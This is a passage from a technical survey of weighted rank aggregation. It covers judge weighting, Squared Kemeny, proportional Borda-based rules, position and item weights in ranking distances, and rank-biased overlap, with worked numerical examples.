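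The accuracy that a given weight implies also depends on the length of the list. Suppose each judge names one item out of n, picking the best with probability h and otherwise picking one of the others at random. The right weight is then log(h(n − 1)/(1 − h)). A judge who finds the best of ten items 40% of the time gets a weight of 1.79, the same as a judge who orders 86% of pairs correctly.

### Assigned and estimated weights

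A traveller who puts 60% of the weight on price is saying that price matters more than location, not that it is right more often, so no data could show the weight to be wrong. Assigned weights can mislead users of a majority rule, who may expect 60% of the weight to carry 60% of the say, when it outvotes all the other weights combined. Assigned weights also need a source of authority. Shareholdings provide one, but a chair who gives one colleague's ranking half the weight of another's has to defend that choice.

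Judges' weights can be estimated from evidence of how reliable each judge is. If the organiser knows the true order of some test items, each judge's accuracy on them gives q directly. Usually the true order is unknown, so reliability and consensus must be estimated from the same data. A common procedure, *expectation-maximization*, starts with equal weights, computes a consensus, measures how closely each judge agrees with it, uses that agreement to set new weights, and repeats.

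A small case shows the circularity. Three judges rank five alternatives. Two submit the same list, and the third differs from them on three of the ten pairs. The consensus is the shared list, so the two agree with it on 100% of pairs and the third on 70%, which gives log-odds weights of infinity and 0.85. The two may have copied each other or share a mistake, but the calculation treats their agreement as proof of skill. Dependence matters even when the reliabilities are correct. Six independent judges with q = 0.6 should outweigh one with q = 0.9, but if three of the six copied one list, the six supply only four independent opinions, with combined odds of only 5.1, compared with 9 for the single judge.

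Judges can exploit these weights. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that under expectation-maximization, paid workers can raise their apparent reliability by siding with the majority, and the resulting loss per round does not shrink to zero over time. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network whose members rank one another's answers. The network is open to the same objection because a member's influence depends partly on how often its comparisons match the final consensus.

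Several methods from 2026 estimate judges' weights along with the consensus:

| Method | Input | What it estimates for each judge |
|---|---|---|
| *AGORA* (2026) | ratings, mainly from language models acting as judges | how well the ratings separate better items from worse ones, without any correct answers to check against |
| *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) | pairwise comparisons by crowd workers | competence, learned by expectation-maximization |
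| *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) | pairwise comparisons by people | how little random noise affects the judge's view of each item's score |
| *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) | comparisons by several judges | how strongly the judge follows the shared ranking, separately from patterns of disagreement |

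All four fit numerical scores to the items, so they produce a list sorted by score rather than a Kemeny ranking. The evidence for them is encouraging when judges differ greatly in reliability, but they have much less to offer panels of similar judges. *AGORA* proves that its advantage over a plain average grows with the spread in reliability, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* reports that its method still works well even when a large share of the workers are spammers.

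Estimates can also be far off. *SP-Rank* (2026) fits Mallows's model to data in which people both vote and predict how others will vote, with separate values of φ for experts and non-experts. With two groups, the relative error in the φ estimated from the votes was 0.03 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. With a third group, the error for experts rose to 0.80. Noisy weights may still be better than none, since *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* concludes that weights measured with error can make up for almost any mix of incompetent voters.

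A judge with a low estimated weight is not necessarily a bad judge. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking* explicitly treats its measure as a judge's sensitivity to the shared ranking, not as the judge's quality. For example, a wine taster who values acidity will systematically disagree with others who value sweetness. Giving that taster less weight is sound when the question is one of fact, but when it is one of taste, it reduces the taster's influence merely for holding a minority preference. Assigned weights, including equal ones, are the better choice for questions of taste.

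### Weights computed from the list itself

*Weighted aggregation of partial rankings using Ant Colony Optimization* (Nápoles, Falcon and colleagues, 2017) combines weights with top-k lists, which may differ in length. The consensus is the complete ranking without ties that minimizes the weighted average of the Hausdorff distances to the lists. Because the consensus has no ties, pairs of items that a judge left unranked add the same amount to the distance for every candidate ranking, so the method amounts to a weighted Kemeny rule in which unranked items come last.

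The weights come from the lists, not from any knowledge of the judges, who are assumed to be equally reliable. The main data come from 14,585 Belgians who ranked 17 attributes of employers. In one survey, they listed their top five. Marketing experts had sorted the attributes into five categories, such as salary, comfort and stability. The items on a top-5 list get relevance scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. For each category, the method adds the scores of the listed items and divides by the highest sum that category could reach. It then scales the five results to add up to 1.

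Nápoles and colleagues weighted each respondent by their scaled score for stability, because stability had the highest average of the five categories. Suppose a respondent lists job security, salary, a pleasant working environment, financial soundness and interesting work. Job security and financial soundness make up the stability category, which scores 1.4 out of a possible 1.8, or 0.78. Salary scores 0.80, comfort 0.21, future prospects 0.07 and status 0. Dividing the stability score by the sum of all five scores gives this respondent a weight of 0.42.

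This weighting gives the most weight to people who already rank stability highly, and none to those who list neither of the two stability attributes. The resulting consensus is a fair summary of what security-minded workers want, but it is biased as a summary of all 14,585 workers because it favours the attributes that determined the weights.

When there are no categories, Nápoles and colleagues set a judge's weight to the share of items the judge ranked without a tie, because they consider fuller lists more informative. This adds to the advantage longer lists already have when every pair counts equally. With 17 items, a top-5 list orders 70 pairs and a complete list orders 136, about twice as many. After weighting, the complete list has 6.6 times the total weight of the top-5 list.

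Their experiments, on the Belgian surveys and 190 other datasets, compare search algorithms by how small a weighted distance each reached. An algorithm modelled on foraging ants did best. The experiments do not compare the weighted consensus with an unweighted one, so there is no evidence yet that either kind of weight improves the result.

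## Rules that give each weight a proportional say

The traveller who puts 60% of the weight on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location wants a list where good reviews can make up for a higher price, but the Kemeny rule returns the plain price order. Lederer and colleagues wanted a rule that gives 51% of the weight roughly 51% of the influence, and found it in Kemeny's other proposal, the "mean" rule. Young and Levenglick dismissed the mean rule in 1978 because it does not always put a Condorcet winner first, and hardly anyone studied it afterwards.

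### Squaring the distance

The mean rule, now called the *Squared Kemeny rule*, returns the ranking r that minimizes

$$\sum_j w_j\,d(r_j,r)^2$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of judge j and d is the Kendall distance. Suppose one judge with weight 0.6 ranks *a b c* and another with weight 0.4 ranks *c b a*.

| Output | Distance from *a b c* | Distance from *c b a* | Kemeny total | Squared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
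| *a b c* | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| *b a c* or *a c b* | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| *b c a* or *c a b* | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| *c b a* | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

The Kemeny rule returns *a b c*. The squared rule returns a tie between *b a c* and *a c b*, each of which agrees with the heavier judge on two pairs and with the lighter judge on one. Because distances are squared, each further swap away from a judge's ranking adds more to the total than the one before. The first swap away from *a b c* adds 0.6 for the heavier judge and removes 0.4 × (9 − 4) = 2 for the lighter one. The next swap adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and removes only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the total is lowest after one swap.

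The same thing happens when price gives the ranking *a b c* and guest rating gives *b c a*. The compromise *b a c* is never the only winner under the Kemeny rule, but it is the only winner under the squared rule whenever price has between 25% and 75% of the weight.

### Six hotels in New Haven

Lederer and colleagues took six hotels that booking.com offered in New Haven, Connecticut, for three nights in July 2024. Sorting them by price and by user score gives two rankings that disagree on 10 of the 15 pairs. The Squared Kemeny ranking moves from the price ranking to the user-score ranking as the weight on price falls.

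| Place | Price only | 70% price | 50% price | 30% price | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | La Quinta | Graduate | Graduate | Graduate | Graduate |
| 2 | Graduate | La Quinta | NHH | H. Marcel | The Study |
| 3 | NHH | NHH | H. Marcel | NHH | H. Marcel |
| 4 | Omni | H. Marcel | La Quinta | The Study | NHH |
| 5 | H. Marcel | The Study | The Study | La Quinta | Omni |
| 6 | The Study | Omni | Omni | Omni | La Quinta |

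With 70% of the weight on price, the ranking follows price on seven of the ten disputed pairs and user score on three. Each further 10 percentage points taken off the weight on price switches one more pair to user score.

Lederer and colleagues turn this behaviour into an axiom, *2-Rankings-Proportionality*. If only two rankings have weight and they disagree on D pairs, the output must agree with each on a share of those pairs equal to its weight, rounded to the nearest whole number of pairs. The squared rule, which minimises the weighted sum of squared distances, satisfies this axiom. For an output that lies between the two rankings, at distance s from the one with weight w, the sum is $w s^2+(1-w)(D-s)^2$, which is smallest at $s=(1-w)D$. An output that does not lie between them has a larger sum than the best one that does.

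The axiom also requires the exponent to be 2. Take any rule that adds up a weighted penalty for each judge. Suppose one judge has weight 1/(2d) and is at distance d from a ranking r, and a second judge has the remaining weight and submits r itself. The first judge is owed exactly half a pair, so r must tie with a ranking one swap closer to that judge. For this to happen, the swap must lower the first judge's unweighted penalty by 2d − 1 times as much as it raises the second's. As the distance grows from 0 to d, the penalty therefore rises by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and these increases add up to d².

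Lederer and colleagues' full theorem, which does not assume a rule of this form, shows that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies 2-Rankings-Proportionality, treats all alternatives alike, keeps a ranking it chooses for each of two groups when the groups combine, and lets a group with enough weight determine the outcome. Young and Levenglick's theorem about the Kemeny rule has the same structure, with a majority condition in place of the proportional one.

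Hotel prices and ratings are numbers, so one could average the numbers instead of the rankings. That would use more information, since a ranking does not show whether a hotel is one dollar cheaper than another or a hundred dollars cheaper. But one would first have to choose a common scale for prices in the hundreds, where lower is better, and ratings out of ten, where higher is better. Rankings do not require that choice, and a single extreme price cannot distort them.

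### A mean and a median

With more than two judges, the difference is easiest to see when the rankings can be placed along a line so that each pair of items switches order at most once from one end to the other.

| Weight | Ranking | Swaps from the start of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | *a b c d e* | 0 |
| 30% | *b c a d e* | 2 |
| 10% | *b c d e a* | 4 |
| 30% | *e d c b a* | 10 |

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking at the median location, 2, which is *b c a d e*. The squared rule returns the ranking at the mean location, 0.3 × (0 + 2 + 10) + 0.1 × 4 = 4, which is *b c d e a*. If the last judge's ranking were much closer to the others, the Kemeny ranking would stay the same, but the squared ranking would change.

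Lederer and colleagues also ranked 25 cities, with 40% of the weight on GDP per capita, 30% on air quality and 30% on sunshine. No criterion has a majority of the weight, yet the top five of the Kemeny ranking are the top five for GDP in the same order: San Francisco, New York, Zurich, Dublin and Sydney. Air quality and sunshine often put two cities in opposite orders, and the weighted majority then follows GDP. Dubai, for example, is first for sunshine and 23rd for air quality. The squared rule keeps San Francisco and New York at the top, followed by Sydney, Toronto and Dubai. Zurich and Dublin, both among the five least sunny cities, drop to 10th and 11th.

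In simulations, the two rules differed most when the judges formed opposing camps. When 75% of the judges had tastes near one point and 25% near another, the Kemeny ranking lay inside the larger camp and the squared ranking lay between the two. In another test, 55% of the rankings were noisy copies of one order and 45% were noisy copies of its reverse. The Kemeny rule returned the larger camp's order, but it switched to the smaller camp's order when that camp's rankings were less noisy. The squared rule returned a ranking between the two orders in both cases.

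When judges were spread evenly over a disc, the two rules produced nearly identical outputs. The least satisfied judges still did better on average under the squared rule if the group considered held less than about 80% of the weight. For larger groups, the Kemeny rule had a small advantage, as expected, because it minimizes the total distance.

### What the squared rule guarantees

Let M be the number of pairs of alternatives. If a ranking has weight α, Lederer and colleagues prove that its distance from the squared output is at most

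$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;M$$

The proof compares the rule's output with the judge's own ranking. If the rule returned the judge's ranking, that judge would add nothing to the objective and the others would add at most $(1-\alpha)M^2$. The objective is no higher at the actual output, where the judge alone adds α times the squared distance between the output and the judge's ranking. This term is therefore also at most $(1-\alpha)M^2$.

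This guarantee is loose. The formula allows a judge with 60% of the weight to disagree with the output on up to 82% of the pairs, and a judge with 80% on up to half. With 50% or less, it guarantees nothing. Lederer and colleagues calculated the true worst cases for six alternatives. The largest possible distance between a ranking and the output falls almost in a straight line as the ranking's weight rises, as it should under a proportional rule, except at low weights, where the rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking that has as much as 17% of the weight.

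For a group of judges with total weight α, the average distance from the output is at most about $M/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$. The bound comes from comparing the output with a random ranking, which disagrees with any judge on about half the pairs. It is informative for groups with more than a quarter of the weight.

### A judge who gets nothing

Lederer later set a stricter standard, under which a ranking with weight α should agree with the output on at least αM of the M pairs of alternatives, rounded down. With five alternatives, and so ten pairs, a judge with 10% of the weight should agree with the output on at least one pair. The squared rule does not always meet this standard.

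| Weight | Ranking | Distance from *e d c b a* | Distance from *e d c a b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | *a b c d e* | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | *a e d c b* | 4 | 3 |
| 30% | *b e d c a* | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | *c d e b a* | 3 | 4 |
| Squared total | | 20.2 | 20.4 |

The squared rule returns *e d c b a*, the reverse of the lightest judge's ranking. Moving *a* above *b* would agree with that judge on one pair and with the judge who ranks *a e d c b*, which would lower the total by 4.0. But the other two judges would each add 2.1, so the rule rejects the swap. The failure grows with the number of alternatives. Lederer constructs similar profiles of any size, and with 50 alternatives the output agrees with the lightest judge on none of the ten pairs that judge is owed.

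Lederer's condition is a minimum, and meeting it does little to ensure a good output. Suppose six judges of equal weight all put *d* and *e* last, in that order, and rank *a*, *b* and *c* above them in different ways. Each is owed one pair of ten, and *d e a b c* gives each of them one, since they all rank *d* above *e*. The output meets the condition although it starts with the two alternatives everyone ranked last. The condition therefore needs to be combined with a rule that also favors good outputs.

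### Proportional Sequential Borda

Lederer's main rule, *Proportional Sequential Borda*, builds the ranking from the top and charges judges for what they get. Each judge starts with a budget equal to its weight times M. In each round, the rule does the following:

1. It computes Borda scores among the remaining alternatives, with each judge's points multiplied by that judge's remaining budget.
2. It places the alternative with the highest score next in the ranking.
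3. It sets a price equal to the number of alternatives still below the new one and splits it among the judges in proportion to how much each contributed to the winning score. No judge pays more than it has left.

Suppose a judge with 60% of the weight ranks *a b c d e* and one with 40% ranks *d e a c b*.

| Round | Budgets | Scores | Placed | Price | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | *a* 32, *d* 22, *b* 18, *c* 16, *e* 12 | *a* | 4 | 3 and 1 |
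| 2 | 3 and 3 | *d* 12, *b* 9, *c* 9, *e* 6 | *d* | 3 | 0.75 and 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 and 0.75 | *b* 4.5, *c* 3, *e* 1.5 | *b* | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.75 | *e* 0.75, *c* 0.25 | *e* | 1 | 0 and 0.75 |

The result is *a d b e c*. The heavier judge pays most of the price of *a*, which leaves the two judges with equal budgets, so the lighter judge's favourite comes next. This ranking agrees with the heavier judge on seven pairs and with the lighter on six, while their weights entitle them to six and four. The Kemeny rule would return *a b c d e*, which agrees with the lighter judge on only three pairs. The ranking *a d b e c* is one of the tied winners under the squared rule.

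The guarantee follows from the prices, because no judge pays more in a round than the number of pairs it gains. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the judge's favourite among the remaining alternatives, and the judge alone gives this favourite a score equal to the judge's budget times the price. The judge's share of the price therefore cannot exceed the number of alternatives that both the judge and the output ranking place below the winner. Lederer also shows that at most 0.75 of the total budget is left over at the end. Every judge has then gained more than αM − 1 pairs, and therefore at least αM rounded down, since pairs come in whole numbers.

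In the profile where the squared rule fails, the judges start with budgets of 1, 3, 3 and 3. The rule places *e* first, and the light judge, who ranks *e* last, spends none of its budget. In the next round, *c* and *d* tie. If the rule takes *d*, the light judge still has its whole budget of 1, while the others are down to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The light judge's favourite, *a*, takes third place, and the output *e d a c b* agrees with the light judge on two pairs. If the rule takes *c* instead, the output is *e c a b d*, which agrees with the light judge on four pairs.

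### Judges who deserve a share together

Ten judges with similar rankings and 2% of the weight each may be guaranteed nothing individually, although together they hold 20%. Under Lederer's strongest condition, for any group of judges with total weight α, the output must contain at least αM pairs, rounded down, that at least one member of the group supports.

Proportional Sequential Borda narrowly violates this condition. Lederer's counterexample has 26 alternatives and eight rankings. Four of the rankings hold 293/325 of the weight, so they are entitled to 293 of the 325 pairs, but they get 292. In the first round, the rule takes about 22.1 from their combined budget for an alternative that gives them only 21 pairs between them, although it takes no more from any single ranking than the number of pairs that ranking gets.

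The *Flow-adjusting Borda rule* prevents this by charging separately for each pair that the new alternative wins. The charge for a pair is at most 1, and only judges who agree with that pair may pay it. Finding payments that cover as many pairs as possible is a *maximum flow* problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Among these payments, the rule picks those spread as evenly as possible relative to what each judge contributed to the winning score.

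In one example, two judges with 35% of the weight each rank *b c a d e* and *c b a d e*, and two with 15% each rank *a d e b c* and *a d e c b*. In the first round, *a*, *b* and *c* all score 26. If the tie goes to *a*, the two heavier judges gain only the pairs of *a* over *d* and *a* over *e*, but Proportional Sequential Borda deducts 2.15 from their combined budgets. The flow rule deducts at most 2. This difference changes the result two rounds later, from *a b d c e* under Proportional Sequential Borda to *a b c d e* under the flow rule, which places *c* above *d* as judges with 70% of the weight prefer.

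Both of Lederer's rules also guarantee every group an average agreement of at least αM/4 − 3/16 pairs per unit of weight. The Squared Kemeny bound is higher for groups with more than about 29% of the weight, but Lederer regards the new guarantee as stronger because it covers groups of any size. When lists are long, a group with half the weight is guaranteed to agree on average with about 29% of the pairs under Squared Kemeny, compared with 12.5% under Lederer's bound. Both bounds are for worst cases, so they don't describe what the rules typically achieve.

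### Which places the pairs come from

Under all these conditions, a pair at the bottom of the ranking counts as much as one at the top. In the example with 60% for *a b c* and 40% for *c b a*, the squared rule ties *a c b* with *b a c*, although the lighter judge only settles the last two places in the first ranking, while the heavier judge's favourite loses first place in the second. In the example along a line, the squared rule puts *a* last even though 30% of the weight puts it first.

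Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, therefore judge an output by its top places. They treat the first k alternatives as a committee with k seats and ask, for every k, whether it represents the judges fairly. Their standard is Michael Dummett's *proportionality for solid coalitions*. If a group of judges ranks the same set of alternatives above all others, that set should get seats in proportion to the group's size. By this standard, *a* should be among the first four in the example along a line, since 30% of four places is more than one. The squared ranking, *b c d e a*, puts it last. Proportional Sequential Borda gives *b c e a d*, which puts it fourth, but Lederer's theorems don't require this.

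Committee elections often use quotas that depend on the number of seats, so a candidate who wins a seat on a committee of three can lose it on a committee of four. The results for different committee sizes then do not fit into one ranking. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes the general remedy, which is to use a rule that never drops a winner when the committee grows and to rank the alternatives in the order they win seats. Aziz and colleagues designed such a rule, *Solid Coalition Refinement*, which treats groups of alternatives that often appear together at the top as if they were parties. It repeatedly gives the next place to the most underrepresented group.

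Skowron, Lackner and colleagues study the same idea in *Proportional Rankings* (2016) for judges who approve a set of alternatives without ordering it. Suppose 50% of users searching for "Armstrong" want pages about Neil, 30% about Lance and 20% about Louis. Sorting by number of approvals puts every page about Neil first. One proportional method gives each user a weight of 1 at the start, 1/2 once the ranking includes one page they approve, 1/3 once it includes two, and so on. The first seven places go to Neil, Lance, Neil, Louis, Neil, Lance and Neil. Each of the three gets one of the next three places, so the first ten contain five pages about Neil, three about Lance and two about Louis.

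Dummett's standard requires perfect agreement within a group, so a single judge who ranks one outside alternative too high can eliminate the group's entire guarantee. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, propose a version in which each distinct outside alternative that interrupts the group's agreement reduces its guaranteed number of places by at most one. They show that no smaller reduction is possible in general, and they construct rankings that meet the guarantee for every k.

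A standard based on pairs suits a user who will read the whole list, and one based on top places suits a user who will look only at the first ten results. The two standards overlap more than one would expect from their definitions. Aziz and colleagues found that when a ranking meets Dummett's standard throughout, the bounds on its distance from each judge are comparable to Squared Kemeny's or slightly better.

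### Majority or proportion

The case for majority rule is strongest when there is one true order to find. Suppose one judge orders 90% of pairs correctly and another 60%, independently, and their lists disagree on ten pairs. With log-odds weights, the stronger judge has 84% of the total weight, so the squared rule follows the weaker judge on two of the ten. But the stronger judge has an 86% chance of being right on any disputed pair. Following that judge on all ten pairs gets 8.6 right on average, while the proportional split gets 7.1.

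Majority rule is also a reasonable choice for electing one person. If 60% of voters rank *a b c* and 40% rank *c b a*, the squared rule may put *b* first, even though most voters rank *a* first. Some would defend *b* as a compromise because nobody ranks it last, but voters electing one person usually expect the majority's favourite to win.

Proportional rules also reward exaggeration, as averages generally do. Suppose judges with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 rank *b a c*, *b c a* and *c b a*. The squared rule returns *b c a*. If the first judge pretends to prefer *a b c*, it returns *b a c*, that judge's true preference. Under the Kemeny rule, the result stays *b c a* despite the pretence. This matters when the rankings come from a committee, but not when they come from criteria such as price, because then no judge has a reason to exaggerate.

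The case for proportional rules is strongest when the weights apply to criteria. If a traveller gives price a weight of 60%, a rule that returns the price order ignores the other 40% of the instruction. Proportional rules also suit friends who combine their favourite restaurants into one list. The case is less clear for hiring committees, although they often need a ranking rather than a single winner because the first applicant may decline, and a department may want its different fields represented near the top. If the members are all trying to judge the same quality, a proportional ranking gives weaker judgements influence without a good reason.

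The case for proportional rules is stronger when the same weights settle many decisions. A group with 49% of the weight may accept losing once, but it could lose every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that score items by their features and then rank one batch after another. Averaging the voters' scoring weights can produce rankings that agree with a minority on no pair of items, for example when the minority's weights are the opposite of the majority's. If the items' features are spread evenly in all directions, averaging the angles between the scoring weights instead guarantees that the rankings agree with each group on its proportional share of pairs over the long run.

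Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three datasets of real preferences. The judges in the original data agreed so much that every rule gave each of them a proportional share. The rules' results differed only after the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, where Proportional Sequential Borda performed best. The choice between a majority rule and a proportional one therefore matters little when judges mostly agree.

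### Short lists

Lederer and colleagues define Squared Kemeny for complete rankings without ties, and Lederer defines the two Borda rules for the same kind of ranking. Extending these rules to top-k lists takes more than filling in the pairwise table.

Unlike under the Kemeny rule, tied last and open tail can disagree on a consensus without ties, because the constant from unordered pairs is now inside a square and affects how much each further reversal adds to the total. Suppose a judge with weight 0.4 lists only *a* among four alternatives, and a judge with weight 0.6 ranks *b c d a*.

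| Output | Squared total, open tail | Squared total, tied last |
|---|---|---|
| *a b c d* | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| *b a c d* | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| *b c a d* | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| *b c d a* | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The three pairs among *b*, *c* and *d* add a fixed 1.5 to the short list's distance under tied last and nothing under open tail. The extra 1.5 already puts the short list far from every output, so each reversal is penalized more and *a* finishes one place higher. A judge thus gains influence by declaring more ties.

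Under the missing convention, a list of ten items has 15 times the weight of a list of three, and squaring the distances increases this to 225 times. Dividing each distance by the number of pairs on the list before squaring would remove the imbalance, but nobody has yet proved that the proportional guarantees would still hold.

Partial lists can make the Borda rules' guarantee impossible to meet. With five alternatives, the guarantee entitles a judge with 60% of the weight to agreement on six of the ten pairs. If that judge names only *a*, the list orders only four pairs, so no output can meet the guarantee. Part of the judge's budget would also stay unspent. A workable version would have to guarantee each judge a share of the pairs that the judge actually ordered. It would also have to set the points for unlisted items, as any Borda count of short lists must.

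Solid Coalition Refinement accepts both ties and short lists. Aziz and colleagues prove that it still meets Dummett's standard when voters rank only some candidates. With such ballots, deleting the voters who rank none of the winning candidates does not change who wins. Earlier proportional methods lack this property because removing ballots changes the quota. Judges who can only supply an unordered set of favourites can use the methods of Skowron and colleagues, but these lose the order within each list.

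## Weights on positions and items

Proportional rules and the Kemeny rule count a pair at the bottom of a ranking as much as a pair at the top, but people who read rankings seldom do. In the Yahoo click data that Kumar and Vassilvitskii used, the click-through rate was 48.8% for the first search result, 14.6% for the second, 8.9% for the third, and 2.7% for both the ninth and the tenth. Swapping the top two results therefore redirects a large share of the clicks, while swapping the last two redirects almost none.

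The harm done by a swap also depends on which items change places. Reversing two news sites that carry the same agency story does little harm, even at the top of the ranking. Putting an unrelated page above them does more harm.

### Three weights in one distance

Kumar and Vassilvitskii charge each reversed pair a product of up to three factors, for the items, their positions and their similarity.

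Item weights multiply each reversed pair's contribution to the distance by $w_iw_j$. An item of weight 3 acts like a block of three items that always move together, so reversing its order with an item of weight 2 counts as reversing 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. If *a*, *b* and *c* have weights 1, 2 and 3, the distance from *a b c* to *b c a* is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5.

For positions, the user sets a weight for each boundary between adjacent places. An item's factor is the average weight of the boundaries it crosses between one ranking and the other, or 1 if it doesn't move. For example, if the boundary between places 1 and 2 has weight 1 and the boundary between places 2 and 3 has weight 0.5, an item that moves from place 1 to place 3 has a factor of 0.75. Each reversed pair adds the product of its two items' factors to the distance.

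| Compared with *a b c* | Kendall distance | With position weights |
|---|---|---|
| *b a c* (top swap) | 1 | 1 |
| *a c b* (bottom swap) | 1 | 0.25 |
| *b c a* | 2 | 1.125 |
| *c b a* | 3 | 2.0625 |

The two swaps add the same amount to the Kendall distance. With position weights, the bottom swap adds a quarter as much as the top one, because both of its items cross the lower-weight boundary and their factors are multiplied.

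The similarity factor is a distance $D_{ij}$ between items *i* and *j*. If *a* and *b* are near-duplicates at distance 0.1 and *c* is at distance 1 from both, then without position weights, swapping *a* and *b* at the top of the list adds 0.1 to the distance between rankings, and swapping *c* with its neighbor at the bottom adds 1.

The footrule can take the same weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii measure an item's movement by the change in the total weight ranked at or above it, rather than by the number of places it moves, then multiply by the item's own weight. For the change from *a b c* to *b c a* with weights 1, 2 and 3, the footrule is 1 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 10, twice the weighted Kendall distance of 5. With item or position weights, the footrule is always between one and two times the Kendall distance, as it is without weights. With similarity weights, neither distance can be more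 than three times the other.

One study compared the order of the results for about 80,000 Yahoo queries with the order of the clicks on them. The correlation between the Kendall and footrule distances was 0.960 without weights and 0.974 to 0.978 with three kinds of position weight. So the choice between the two distances matters less when top positions count more, although this is no evidence that the weights are right.

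Kumar and Vassilvitskii also state that their distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but this fails with position weights. In the table, *c b a* is 2.0625 from *a b c*, while the route through *a c b* adds 0.25 for the bottom swap and 1.125 for moving *a* from first place to last, a total of 1.375. Their proof treats the position factors as item weights, which works for any one pair of rankings, but the factors change when the rankings do. The bounds between the two distances still hold because they compare both distances on the same pair of rankings.

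Farzad Farnoud and Olgica Milenkovic avoid the problem by defining the distance as the smallest total weight of neighbour swaps that turn one ranking into the other, a definition Vigna (2014) discusses in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*. With the same boundary weights, the distance from *a b c* to *c b a* is 2. The swaps are *b* and *c* (0.5), then *a* and *c* at the top (1), then *a* and *b* (0.5). Going through a third ranking can't give a smaller total, because that route is also a series of neighbour swaps.

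### A top-k list as an all-or-nothing weight

Suppose a judge has the complete ranking *a b c d e* in mind but submits only *a b*. Under the open-tail convention, the result is the same as submitting the complete ranking and giving each pair a weight of 1 if at least one of its items is in the top two, and 0 otherwise.

Two of the conventions for short lists come from different ways of combining item weights, where listed items have weight 1 and unlisted items have weight 0. If a pair's weight is the larger of its two items' weights, the pair counts when at least one item is listed, as in the open-tail convention. If it is their product, the pair counts only when both are listed, as in the convention that treats unlisted items as missing.

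The weight can take intermediate values instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at a cut-off. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* gives an example from Katherine Baldiga and Jerry Green in which 49 judges rank *a b c*, 48 rank *c b a* and 3 rank *b c a*. Pairs that include a judge's first choice have weight 1, and the pair formed by the second and third choices has weight t.

| t | *a* against *b* | *a* against *c* | *b* against *c* | Kemeny ranking |
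|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete lists) | 49–51 | 49–51 | 52–48 | *b c a* |
| 1/2 | 49–27 | 49–49.5 | 27.5–48 | *c a b* |
| 0 (top-1 lists) | 49–3 | 49–48 | 3–48 | *a c b* |

With complete lists, *b* wins because it beats both other alternatives in pairwise comparisons, although only three judges rank it first. With top-1 lists, *a* wins, although it loses to both others when all pairs count. An organiser who asks judges for one name instead of three has therefore chosen a weight on positions, perhaps without knowing it.

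### Weights that fade with depth

*Rank-biased overlap*, which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced to compare search results, measures similarity without counting pairs. Let $A_d$ be the share of items that the first d places of two lists have in common. The measure is a weighted average of these shares over all depths:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-\theta)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}\theta^{\,d-1}A_d$$

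Rank-biased overlap is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Its parameter θ, called the *persistence*, lies between 0 and 1. Most authors write it as p, but it is unrelated to the penalty parameter p for top-k lists. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) explains it as the probability that a reader going down the two lists continues from one place to the next. On average, the reader looks at ten places when θ = 0.9 and two when θ = 0.5.

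The lists 1 2 3 4 and 5 4 2 6 share no items at depths 1 and 2, a third of their items at depth 3 and half at depth 4. RBO has a range of possible values because the items after depth 4 are unknown. For θ = 0.9, it is 0.19 if the lists never share another item and 0.71 if they agree as much as possible from then on. For θ = 0.5, the range is only 0.09 to 0.13. Four places are enough to describe what an impatient reader (low θ) sees but not what a patient reader (high θ) sees, so θ should suit the length of the lists.

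Search results often contain ties. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found that, on average, 77% of the systems submitted each year to a web search competition between 2009 and 2014 produced ties. Breaking ties by document number inflates the overlap between two lists because it puts the tied documents in the same order on both. Corsi and Urbano instead treat a tie as an unknown order and give each tied item partial credit. If three items tie for places 4 to 6, each has a 2/3 probability of being in the top five, so each counts as two-thirds present at depth 5. Their formulas also cover the approach of Webber and colleagues, who treated a tie as real and would put all three items in place 4.

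Vigna's index adds up the weights of the item pairs on which two rankings agree, subtracts the weights of those on which they disagree, and scales the result to run from −1 to 1. A pair's weight is the sum of 1/rank for its two items, so the top two items form a pair with weight 1 + 1/2. Vigna adds the two terms because multiplying them would give an exchange between the first and last items almost no weight. The sum also works for top-k lists, where an unlisted item gets an infinite rank and contributes 0, so a pair has zero weight only if neither item is listed.

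Vigna takes each item's position from an accepted reference ranking if there is one. Otherwise, Vigna computes the index once with the positions from each of the two rankings and averages the two values.

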